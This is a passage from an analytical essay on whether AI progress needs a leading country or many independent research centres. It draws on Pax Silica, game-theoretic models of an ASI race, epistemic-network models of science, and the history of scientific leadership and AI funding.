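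The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the September essay an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and to exclude China from AI governance, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the clearest current example of a leading country organising AI cooperation. Helberg and representatives of Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. The declaration, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, recalls Trump's call for the United States to lead "a new era of international economic diplomacy". The initiative aims to build a coalition of trusted partners that can compete with China on AI supply chains, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*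 (2026).

Pax Silica grew quickly, and by June 2026 its members included India, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Argentina, Kazakhstan and the European Union, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and describes the group's purpose as sustaining American leadership in critical technologies. He also lists the criticisms: members have no binding obligations, the group lacks focus, the United States dominates it, and it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

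The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 was meant to turn these shared aims into practical work. Its ten signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Anews reported that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

The signatories agreed that they want to protect sensitive technologies, which include goods, software, materials, knowledge and components, and critical infrastructure, which includes ports, energy supplies and computer networks. They promised to cooperate in fighting the theft and smuggling of AI technologies and in enforcing their own policies on access. The State Department's text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), proposes five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors,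 supply chains, secure hubs for those supply chains, and the security of AI itself. Participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report by WAM, the UAE's state news agency.

Partners have their own reasons to join. In Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, Erez Askal, who heads Israel's national AI directorate, said that countries achieve technological sovereignty through "Collaborative Sovereignty and deep alliances" rather than in isolation. The signatories also want to reduce excessive dependencies. That aim may eventually conflict with Helberg's wish to make American-led systems the default, since partners would then depend on the United States instead.

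Pax Silica supports the leader-based view up to a point. The United States convened the group, hosts its meetings and has the market that others want to enter. But it cannot supply the whole good alone. Anthropic attributes the democracies' advantage in computing power to companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as American ones. The United States resembles the large country in the buoy example after that country's decline, because it has the most to gain but needs partners to cover the cost. Pax Silica may therefore fit Snidal's small group better than Kindleberger's single stabiliser. Its members cooperate mainly on supply chains and security, and the group has not yet faced a change in US policy.

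Asked about the declaration, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groups, VOA reported.

### A lead that might never end

In the older theory, every leader eventually declines, so cooperation that depends on a leader is temporary. Some people think AI could break this pattern. If AI systems help build better ones, the country with the best systems may also improve fastest. Anthropic argues that more computing power allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms and in turn a durable lead. In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal.

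Faster progress makes any given lead more valuable. If a follower stays 12 months behind and capability doubles every 12 months, the leader's systems are twice as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every three months, the same delay makes them 16 times as capable. In both cases, the follower still reaches the leader's present level a year later. The lead becomes permanent only if the follower falls further behind, perhaps for lack of chips, or the leader uses its advantage to stop the follower from catching up.

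Katzke and Futerman identify two conditions for a decisive military advantage of this kind. ASI would have to produce a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because the leader could not dominate a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Experts disagree about whether either condition would hold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against ASI, and others who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

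Katzke and Futerman ask what a rival would do if it also believed the two conditions, which they do not dispute. A nuclear-armed state that expected to lose its deterrent permanently would have reason to act before the project finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the conflict limited. If it could steal the research, it might not need to attack, but the leader would then lose its lead.

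They consider three ways the leader might avoid this. The rival might not understand what ASI could do, but then it would not be racing, and the leader would have no reason to hurry. The leader might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely for a project that needs so much electricity, equipment and staff. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, which requires a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. In one war game they cite, the trailing countries regularly resorted to direct military conflict. This suggests that real countries might do the same, but players in a simulation don't suffer the consequences of a real war.

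A state could still decide to race. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own ASI and a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI if the United States does not. Because it considers these outcomes equally bad, it would race. But the 20 percent depends partly on what the United States does. If American restraint made Chinese restraint likely enough to bring that figure below 10 percent, the same government would hold back.

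They model this as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the other side holds back. Restraint is then the better choice when

10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is more than one in nine. Very little trust is enough, but only because a lone winner gets so little. If winning alone were worth 9, each side would need to think the other more likely than not to hold back. At 12, racing would be better whatever the other side did, and the situation would become a prisoner's dilemma.

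The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is largely about how much a solo victory is worth. Katzke and Futerman rate it low because the winner would have risked a war, might lose control of the system, and would have given whoever controlled it enormous power at home. Someone who thinks those dangers are manageable and a Chinese victory would be catastrophic would value a solo victory more highly. The model also does not specify how either side would learn that the other was holding back, which is why Katzke and Futerman want an agreement with verification.

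Rendall and colleagues criticize a race for ASI, but they accept that the United States could seek a general technological advantage without one. Bessent's remarks and Pax Silica's declarations fit that more modest aim. The researchers add that China does not yet appear determined to race for ASI. But Beijing has to infer American intentions from actions such as chip restrictions, which look much the same whether Washington wants a one-year lead or a permanent one.

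## The case for many separate research centres, and the case against

A tightly integrated international project can be as uniform as a national one. Suppose five countries merge their AI research into one laboratory, with one director, one budget and one research plan. The laboratory could probably survive the departure of one member, but if the plan were wrong, all five countries would be wrong together, just as if they had all copied a single leading country.

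Pluralists therefore care less about who runs a project than about how many approaches researchers are trying at once. They want a promising method to survive somewhere even if most centres abandon it. They are concerned with the durability of the research itself, and a method can outlast the institutions and the national lead that once supported it.

Separate research centres resemble the helpers in Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle, who work separately but watch one another. Polanyi assumed that watching helps. Later philosophers of science built mathematical models to find out when watching does harm, and how a community should divide its effort between rival methods.

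### Why everyone should not choose the best method

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between the old theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. The evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49 until an experiment reverses the odds. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all work on phlogiston before the experiment and all abandon it when they hear the result. Kitcher calls this a badly run community because, with the evidence so close, some chemists should be working on each theory.

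Kitcher also gives the real example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit in South Africa, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their stubbornness, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

In Kitcher's main example, chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork, and they agree that crystallography is more promising. Each chemist who wants the best personal chance of success therefore picks crystallography. If it doesn't work on this molecule, nobody finds the structure.

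Kitcher describes the chance that a method succeeds with *n* people working on it as

p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

where *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Each new person adds less than the one before. If only one of the two methods can work, a community of *N* people does best by putting

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

of them on the more promising method.

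With 20 chemists, *p₁* at 0.5 for crystallography, *p₂* at 0.3 for model building, and *k* at 0.2, the best split is 11 on crystallography and 9 on model building. This gives the community almost a 70 percent chance of finding the structure, compared with 49 percent if all 20 use crystallography. Once 11 chemists are using crystallography, the other nine would raise the chance of success by less than 5 percentage points if they joined them, but by 25 points if they built models.

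Selfish chemists may do better as a group than high-minded ones. Suppose they all want a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A chemist then has a reason to leave the crowded method. In the example, 14 chemists settle on one method and 6 on the other, and the community's chance of success is 68 percent, close to the best possible.

Competition for a prize works less well when a method needs a critical mass. Suppose each method reaches its full potential with eight people but makes little progress with one or two. A split of 12 and 8 would give the community an 80 percent chance of success. But if all 20 start on crystallography, each has a 2.5 percent chance of the prize. Someone who left alone to build models would have only about 1.3 percent, so nobody leaves and the community's chance of success stays at 50 percent. Three people who could leave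 together would each have about 3.2 percent, so they would switch. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors who can move their whole staff at once may make a community more flexible.

A government with its own research programme can move even more people at once, which may be the best argument for separate national centres. Kitcher mentions national loyalty only briefly, as one of several motives that might help spread effort across methods.

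His optimism about prizes has not held up well, because it assumes that scientists know how promising each method is and how many others are using it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), Muldoon and Weisberg found that scientists with only limited information of this kind no longer divide their work in the best way. The same survey describes a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which each scientist leaves exploration to the others, so the community explores too little. Countries face a similar temptation, because they can read the results of exploratory programmes that others paid for.

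### How sharing results can lose the better method

Researchers who start out divided between methods may soon persuade one another to choose the same one. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* begins with four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment that they understand well and a new one that might be better or worse. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better, so only two of them try the new one.

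Suppose the new treatment is better, but both researchers who try it get disappointing results. Each such result turns up 40 percent of the time if the new treatment is better and 60 percent of the time if it is worse. After all four researchers see both results, their estimates of the chance that the new treatment is better fall to about 18, 30, 32 and 46 percent. Every estimate is below half, so they all use the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new treatment from further work on the old one, so they never discover their mistake.

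The chance of two such results in a row is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen to about 56 percent and she would have run another trial.

Zollman then simulated larger groups with a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. The old treatment works 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. In each round, every researcher tests the treatment she prefers 1,000 times, then revises her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is linked to. The group succeeds if everyone becomes more than 99.99 percent sure that the new treatment is better, and fails if everyone returns to the old one.

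Zollman compared three networks of researchers. In a cycle, each researcher hears from only two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle plus one researcher who is linked to everybody, and in a complete network everybody hears from everybody. Across 10,000 runs at each size, the cycle found the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six people, and those with fewer links were again slower and more reliable. In a sparse network, an unlucky result discourages only a few people, and someone else usually continues testing the treatment.

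Philosophers often illustrate the effect with research on stomach ulcers. A 1954 study examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, and for about two decades few researchers looked for any. Bacteria cause most ulcers, and the two researchers who established this won a Nobel Prize in 2005. But philosophers now dispute whether the 1954 study's wide circulation caused the delay.

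### When fewer links help

Zollman thought the ranking of the three networks would stay the same however much the treatments differed. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested this by rerunning his model with many more settings. With ten researchers, the cycle's advantage over the complete network shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time. The advantage disappeared at 52.5 percent.

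Larger groups also gained little from having fewer links. With groups of 100 and Zollman's original success rates, researchers in the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12 percent of runs, and those in the cycle found it in every run. But the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network. The cycle's advantage was greatest when there were few researchers, each one collected little data per round, and the two treatments were almost equally good.

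Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation" in the abstract of their preprint. The published article says, more mildly, that the results should lower confidence in the effect to some degree, and cites two experiments with human subjects that found some evidence for a similar effect.

Whether AI research falls within this narrow range depends on what counts as a researcher. Thousands of people publish on AI, so if each counts, the field is probably too large to benefit from sparse communication. But only a few large national programmes exist, and each can afford only a few very large experiments. When they choose between two expensive methods whose merits are still unclear, they look more like Zollman's small group. The comparison is loose, and Rosenstock and colleagues caution that nobody knows which real communities these models describe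 well.

There are also better ways to protect a promising method than withholding results. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest including some researchers who are stubborn or like to explore, and requiring more data before anyone rejects a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Frey and Šešelja in which a fully connected group does better than a sparse one when scientists hesitate before abandoning a theory.

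Openness has another advantage in a field where companies pay for much of the research. The encyclopedia also describes a model by Holman and Bruner in which some participants promote a product for money and ignore contrary evidence. In the model, scientists with more links to one another are better protected from these participants because they see more results from honest colleagues.

Stubbornness also has drawbacks, because variety helps only while the answer is uncertain. According to *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, the mechanisms that create variety can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. The models therefore give more support to centres that choose their methods separately and share their results than to centres that work in isolation.

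### Five centres and one good method

Having many research centres makes it less likely that all of them will abandon a good method, provided the centres decide independently. Suppose five centres are working on a method that will eventually succeed, and each has a 0.3 chance of giving it up. If they decide independently, the chance that all five give it up is 0.3 to the power of five, or about 0.002. If they all follow the same leader, funder or fashion, the chance is 0.3, the same as for a single centre.

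Most real centres fall between full independence and always deciding together. If the five move together in one case in ten and decide independently in the rest, the chance of losing the method is about 0.03. That is far below 0.3, so the centres still give most of the protection that full independence would. But it is 13 times the risk under full independence, and nearly all of it comes from the shared decisions.

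Independent centres can also prolong work on bad methods. Suppose a method will not work, and each of five centres independently has a 0.7 chance of recognising this and stopping. The chance that all five stop is about 0.17, so at least one will probably continue to spend money on it. Nobody can tell at the time whether a centre that persists is working on a good method or a bad one.

### Neural networks in their unpopular years

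Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of the links between simple units, are the best-known AI method to have survived neglect. Researchers had many of the main ideas by the 1980s. But for much of the 1990s and 2000s, other methods often worked better with the computers and data available, and neural networks went out of fashion.

Researchers in several countries kept working on neural networks. In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima had published an early layered network for recognising images in 1980, and Yann LeCun developed a related design at Bell Labs in the United States. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, working in Germany and Switzerland, published a network with a long-term memory in 1997. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal also continued to work on neural networks. In 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds long-running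 research groups, started a programme under Hinton that brought researchers in the field together.

CIFAR fits the pluralist argument well, because a funder outside the leading country backed a method that much of the field had abandoned. It is weaker evidence that the variety had to come from different countries. LeCun did much of his work in the United States, where universities, companies and public agencies funded research independently, so a large country can have many separate centres of its own. CIFAR's programme also included researchers based abroad, including LeCun, which made it an international collaboration as well as a Canadian one.

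Keeping the method alive was not enough to make it succeed. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, attribute the long delay partly to what the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls a hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds only if suitable chips, software and data exist, whatever its merits. Graphics processors, which chip makers had developed for video games, turned out to suit neural networks. Early successes then attracted money, which paid for more data and computers and led to further successes.

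Much of what neural networks needed to succeed came from the United States. When Hinton's group won an image-recognition contest in 2012, it used graphics chips from Nvidia, a Californian company, and a large set of labelled photographs that researchers at American universities had assembled. Google bought the group's start-up the following year. Canada's support for neural networks did not make it the leader in AI. Researchers in several countries had kept the method available, but American chips, data and money did much to determine when it succeeded and who gained most.

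The example is also subject to survivorship bias, because people tell this story about neural networks but not about unpopular methods that never succeeded. A country running its own programme can also choose the wrong approach. Japan's Fifth Generation project, for instance, spent about ten years from 1982 on computers designed for logical inference and fell well short of its aims.

### Is AI research becoming more uniform?

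The success of neural networks may have made it harder for the next unpopular method to survive. Klinger and colleagues investigated this by sorting AI preprints from a large online archive into topics. Of these papers, 94 percent dated from after 2012.

The researchers measured variety in three ways. The first was how evenly the papers were spread across topics, and the second also included how different the topics were. Both rose strongly after 2012 and then stalled from 2017. The third was the sum of the differences between topics, however few papers each had, and it rose and levelled off earlier. When the researchers changed their definition of AI or their way of sorting papers, they generally found the same rise and stall, and in some cases a decline. Their results are better evidence that variety stopped growing than that it shrank.

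The difference between companies and other institutions was clearer. Companies accounted for about 10 percent of participation in AI papers, roughly ten times their share in other fields in the archive. The researchers repeatedly compared samples of 1,000 papers with company authors and 1,000 without, all from after 2015, and the company papers were less varied on every measure. Companies concentrated on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers and needs a lot of data and computing power. They did less work on other methods, on social and ethical questions, and on applications such as health.

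The papers run only to 2020, before the chatbot boom. The analysis counts topics, so two papers that apply the same method to images and to speech can look varied. It doesn't compare countries, and it can't include research that companies keep secret. It therefore can't show whether national centres are becoming more alike, although the results for companies suggest that private money alone won't preserve much variety.

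Klinger and colleagues give several reasons why a field might settle on one method too early. When a method is popular, people train in it and build software and specialised equipment for it, which makes it still more attractive. Researchers also have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology rather than preserve an alternative, because they would carry the burden of preserving it themselves but share the benefit with everyone.

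Shared tests can have a similar effect. In the late 1980s, American defence officials began to have the speech-recognition teams they funded compete on the same data, and common benchmarks later became normal throughout AI. Benchmarks let centres easily check each other's progress, even when they distrust each other. But if every funder relies on the same ones, a method that starts badly can lose support everywhere at once, so the five centres in the earlier example could all drop it despite their separate budgets.

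Variety has practical uses beyond keeping old ideas alive. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with older methods of searching possible moves. Klinger and colleagues also point out that deep learning works better in advertising, which has plenty of data, than in education, which has less. If everyone uses the same design, no one has an alternative ready when a serious defect appears.

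### What separate centres cost

The most obvious objection to separate centres is that they pay for the same work more than once. If five centres each spend $1 billion training similar models, together they spend $5 billion and may learn little more than one would alone. New knowledge usually costs much more to produce than to copy, so pooling the work saves money.

Pluralists can reply that some repetition is useful, since one more trial might have rescued the better treatment in Zollman's example. But this argument supports repeating doubtful experiments, and centres are more likely to repeat whatever already looks successful. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by Hopenhayn and Squintani in which competition draws too many researchers into the areas that seem most rewarding. Five governments that all want a national chatbot could bear the full expense of running separate centres and get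 very little variety in research.

Centres may also be too small. Suppose only one of five methods can work, and each has a 15 percent chance of success if fully staffed. If full staffing takes a fifth of the world's researchers and computers, five separate centres can try all five methods, with a combined chance of 75 percent, compared with 15 percent for a joint project on one method. But if full staffing takes all the world's researchers and computers, each centre has only about a tenth of that 15 percent chance under Kitcher's critical-mass curve. The five centres together then have about an 8 percent chance, while the joint project still has 15 percent.

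The answer therefore depends on how much of the world's capacity one serious attempt requires. Frontier AI requires a larger share than most research does, because training the most capable systems is so expensive. Theory, safety testing and small experiments with new methods need less. Small centres kept neural network research going for years on modest budgets, but they couldn't show what the method would do with far more data and computing power.

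Having many separate centres also increases the risk of a serious accident or leak. If each of five centres has a 5 percent chance of one over ten years, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 23 percent. Separate centres help a good method survive because only one of them has to preserve it, but one is also enough to release something harmful. Safety therefore depends less on the average standard of care than on the most careless centre, and no common authority can make that centre improve.

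A pluralist could answer that a single project is dangerous too, because a flaw in its one design would affect every system built on it. Five different designs are safer than one shared design if the damage from an accident stays local, but if a centre loses control of a model that anyone can copy, the other four gain little from having built theirs differently. Governments could also agree on minimum safety rules and leave the choice of methods to each centre, but they would have to enforce those rules, which would take away some of the independence that defines pluralism.

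More centres also make it harder for everyone to hold back from racing. In the version of Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma where winning alone is worth 9, restraint is the better choice only if the chance that every rival also holds back is above 0.5. If each rival has a 0.8 chance of holding back, restraint is better when there is one rival. With four independent rivals, the chance that all of them hold back falls to about 0.41, so racing is better.

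Competing to be first can also damage the research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in a model by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, rewarding whoever publishes first pushes scientists towards smaller samples and less reliable findings. Klinger and colleagues describe similar fears that competition between AI companies and between countries may encourage developers to neglect safety and pursue quick returns. Kitcher's model, in which prize-seekers spread out across methods, does not allow for them hurrying or cutting corners.

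These risks come mainly from many groups building frontier systems. Much of the benefit of pluralism comes from many groups exploring methods and checking results, which most of them can do without a frontier system of their own. A country could support several such groups without adding another competitor to the race.

Groups like these would still need occasional access to very large computers to learn whether a new method works at scale. A shared facility could provide it while each group kept its own staff and research plan. But if one committee allocated all the computer time, its mistakes would affect every group at once. To protect unpopular methods, the facility would have to let more than one body allocate time.

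## How long countries have led science, and why they stopped

All three views depend partly on how long a country usually stays ahead. If leads normally lasted many centuries, there would be little reason to worry about cooperation that relies on one country's lead. The best-known estimate comes from Mitsutomo Yuasa, who in 1962 applied his 25 percent threshold for a centre of science to the sixteenth to twentieth centuries.

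Yuasa took his results from a chronology of science and technology published in Tokyo by Heibonsha in 1956, and he also used the American Webster's Biographical Dictionary. He calculated each country's share of the entries over time and found that five countries had passed 25 percent. Later writers have repeated the finding with different dates.

| Country | Yuasa's dates | Years | A common later version | Years |
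|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1540–1610 | 70 | 1504–1610 | 106 |
| Britain | 1660–1730 | 70 | 1660–1750 | 90 |
| France | 1770–1830 | 60 | 1760–1840 | 80 |
| Germany | 1810–1920 | 110 | 1875–1920 | 45 |
| United States | from 1920 | still leading | from 1920 | still leading |

Yuasa's own dates are better to use, and the 1504 in the later version is probably a mistake for 1540. The four completed leads average 78 years by his dates and 80 by the later ones, but the agreement is a coincidence, since Germany's lead lasted 110 years by his dates and 45 by the later ones.

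The average of 78 years also leaves out the American lead, which had not ended by 2026. Counting it up to that year gives 416 years of leadership and four endings, so a lead has about a 1 percent chance of ending each year and an expected length of about 104 years. But four endings are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 95 percent interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.5 percent a year, which corresponds to an average lead of 40 to 380 years.

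### Problems with the count

Yuasa chose the threshold of 25 percent, and nothing in the theory of science requires it. Hou and Yang (2019), in *From the United States to China*, call it widely accepted and also use it to decide which research topics count as central. Up to three countries can pass it at once, so a country can pass it without being in first place. By Yuasa's dates, France and Germany were both centres from 1810 to 1830.

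European science also had no centre from 1610 to 1660 and from 1730 to 1770, but research continued. William Harvey described the circulation of the blood in 1628, and in the later period Carl Linnaeus was classifying plants in Sweden while Leonhard Euler did mathematics in Russia and Prussia. If Yuasa's count is right, these gaps cover 90 of the 380 years before 1920, which is evidence against the view that research needs a leading country.

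The dates are also less exact than they look. *The spatial-temporal transfer of scientometrics research topics based on citation analysis* (Hou and Yang, 2018) describes a later study by Liang, Feng and Wu, who used 4,087 records from two chronologies. That would be about 100 records a decade if they were spread evenly over four centuries. With 100 records, chance alone can make a true share of 25 percent appear as anywhere from 17 to 33 percent, so a country could gain or lose its status without any real change in its science.

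More records would not remove the bias of the editors who decide which discoveries deserve an entry, because editors usually know more about some countries than others. Yuasa also considered only the West, so his list could not include any earlier centre in China or the Islamic world.

Counts for single fields only partly match Yuasa's dates. The sociologist Joseph Ben-David collected several in *The Rise and Decline of France as a Scientific Centre* (1970). One counts discoveries in heat, light, magnetism and electricity in five-year periods from 1771 to 1900. Britain made the most in seven of the eight periods up to 1810, when Yuasa has France as the centre. Germany made the most in all ten periods after 1850, which fits Yuasa's dates well. In medicine, France led from 1800 to 1829 and Germany from then until 1910, when the United States took over.

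Historians who did not rely on counts have also disagreed about which country led and when. Merz (1906) credited nineteenth-century France with finished works, Germany with the largest amount of research, and England with new ideas. He also thought that by the century's end "no science" belonged pre-eminently to one nation, although Yuasa has Germany leading for another two decades. Physics Today's *Science superpowers* (2010) relays an account of a *Nature* essay that puts the centre of science in France in 1740, then in Germany, then in Britain.

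Yuasa's broad finding that scientific leadership moves between countries holds, since no list has one country leading throughout. The period of about 80 years is not a law, so it gives no reason to expect the American lead to end on a particular date.

### Why leads end

A country can lose its lead in science while its own output is still growing. Suppose it produces 40 percent of the world's results, and its output grows by 3 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 6 percent. After about 24 years, its output has doubled but its share has fallen to about 25 percent. The historian J. Rogers Hollingsworth and two colleagues gave this kind of explanation for the United States in a *Nature* essay, arguing that the relative decline of the American economy was helping science elsewhere (Mattmiller, 2008, *UW-Madison historian predicts the end of science ‘superpowers’*).

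Other explanations concern the leading country itself. Zhao Hongzhou and Jiang Guohua (1985), in *Shifting of world's scientific center and scientists' social ages*, estimated the best age for making discoveries and derived a formula that links a country's achievements to the number and ages of its scientists. They claimed that the formula partly explained Yuasa's pattern.

Ageing could cause a country's science to decline. If a country recruits 1,000 scientists aged 30 at once, and then 200 more of the same age every ten years, their average age after 20 years is about 46. If people make most of their discoveries earlier than that, output per scientist will fall even though nobody has left. But decline can also cause ageing, because a country whose science is already losing money and prestige hires fewer young people.

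Ben-David thought organisation mattered more. In his account, French science flourished after the Revolution because scientists gained posts and status, while research itself remained a private activity. By the 1830s, politics, business and industry offered talented young people as much freedom as science and at least as much money. Enthusiasm for science cooled, as it had in England after a similar political settlement.

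That explains why France slowed down but not why it failed to catch up again, which Ben-David blamed on central control. The French state preferred to give each institution one narrow purpose and avoid duplication. In 1868 it set up the École pratique des hautes études, which trained research workers under the best scientists in Paris. Ben-David considered the idea more advanced than anything in Germany, but the school could not award degrees and had hardly any staff of its own. Because it already did the job, nobody needed to build another. In the United States, and to some extent in Britain, rivals would have copied it and tried to improve on it.

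Centralisation alone does not explain why France lost its lead, because France was just as centralised in the early nineteenth century, when Paris was the only place where scientists pursued every field at an advanced level. Ben-David argues that science changed. Around 1800 it was mostly the work of individuals, who needed little organisation. By the second half of the century it needed laboratories, teams and systematic training, and French institutions were slow to adapt. In earlier work he had argued that German universities did better partly because they belonged to many different states and competed for professors.

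If Ben-David is right, having many separate centres at home may keep a country ahead. He compared a few countries whose fates he already knew, so his evidence can't rule out other causes, such as Germany's faster industrial growth. But it suggests that a leader's best institutions can become a handicap because they suit the science of the period in which the country rose.

### Losing people and losing buildings

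Governments have also damaged their own science deliberately. From 1933 the Nazi regime dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and from Austrian ones after it annexed Austria in 1938. Göttingen, then perhaps the world's leading centre for mathematics and physics, lost Emmy Noether, Richard Courant and Max Born, among others. A few years later, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings.

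In *Bombs, brains, and science*, the economist Fabian Waldinger (2016) used these two disasters to find out whether research depends more on people or on facilities. This is normally hard to tell because successful departments attract both. But neither the dismissals nor the bombing depended on how well a department was doing. Some departments lost most of their scientists and others lost none, and the same was true of their buildings. Waldinger could therefore compare the output of physics, chemistry and mathematics departments that had suffered different losses.

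When a department lost 10 percent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, compared with 0.05 when it lost 10 percent of its buildings. A standard deviation measures how widely output varies between departments. If output followed a normal curve, the loss of scientists would move an average department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the loss of buildings would move it to the 48th.

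The larger difference was in how long the damage lasted. Bombed departments had caught up by the early 1960s, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, nearly half a century after the first dismissals. Losing star scientists did much more harm than losing others because, Waldinger argues, stars attract other successful scientists. A department that loses a star can fill the post but may recruit less able people for decades.

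This is strong evidence about departments, but the dismissals can't explain the end of Germany's lead in Yuasa's count, which he dates to 1920, thirteen years before Hitler came to power. By then Germany had lost the First World War, and scientists in the victorious countries were boycotting their German colleagues. The dismissals may have prolonged Germany's decline. In 1900, 70 percent of Europe's papers in science, engineering and related fields had at least one author based in Germany. By 1970, after the dismissals, defeat in the Second World War and the division of the country, Germany's share was below 10 percent.

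Waldinger's method also misses any harm that every department suffered equally, and it does not count the émigrés' later work abroad. Many continued their research in Britain and the United States, so science as a whole kept researchers whom Germany had permanently lost. This supports the view that research outlasts any one country's lead.

Germany and France, both former leaders, later recovered much of their scientific standing but not the lead. *A Century of Science* (2017) finds that Germany's Max Planck Society was the fifth most cited institution in the world late in the twentieth century and the second in the early twenty-first, when the French national research centre was fourth. Both are networks of many institutes, which raises their rank relative to single universities.

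### When governments stopped paying for AI

AI research has lost government support several times, and the United States kept its lead each time. In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. In his 1973 report, he accepted that industrial automation and computer models of the brain had a future, but he was scathing about attempts to connect the two by building general-purpose robots.

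One of Lighthill's main objections was that methods that worked on toy problems would fail on large ones. A program with ten choices at every step must consider 10 billion sequences to look ten steps ahead. The Council cut its support for most AI research, which survived at only a few universities. Edinburgh, which had built one of the first robots able to assemble objects by sight and touch, was hit hard.

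Funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, which planned to spend about £350 million on information technology, including AI, over five years. The government provided some £200 million and industry the rest. By then Geoffrey Hinton, who had earned his doctorate at Edinburgh, had left for the United States after struggling to find funding in Britain. His is only one case, but it is consistent with Waldinger's finding that lost funding is easier to restore than lost researchers.

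Alvey was a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the Japanese trade ministry had begun a year earlier, hoping to build computers that could reason, converse and translate. The engineers wanted to run thousands of logical deductions in parallel on special hardware, using methods developed partly in Edinburgh and Marseille. The project cost more than ¥50 billion, or roughly $400 million. It produced working parallel machines and trained many young researchers, but cheap general-purpose computers from American companies improved so quickly that hardly anyone wanted the special ones. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

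The main effect of Japan's Fifth Generation project may have been on other countries. Fear of Japan helped American officials win support for their own programme, and the European Community started ESPRIT, which paid companies and universities in different member states to do computing research together. ESPRIT ran in several phases until 1998, after both the Fifth Generation and Britain's Alvey programme had ended. It spread its money over much of computing, though, and no country or company staked its reputation on one design.

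In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, was the main early sponsor of AI. From 1963 it gave a few universities large grants and left them free to choose their problems. That changed after 1969, when Congress told the military to fund only research with a direct military use. In 1971 the agency started a five-year, $15 million programme on speech recognition. One of the resulting systems had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, but the agency did not fund the next stage.

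Military funding boomed again in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. It promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage a battle. Impatient managers cut much of the AI work from 1987. The vehicle was slow and unreliable, but the programme produced faster parallel computers, better speech recognition and a tool that the armed forces used to plan military transport in the 1991 Gulf War.

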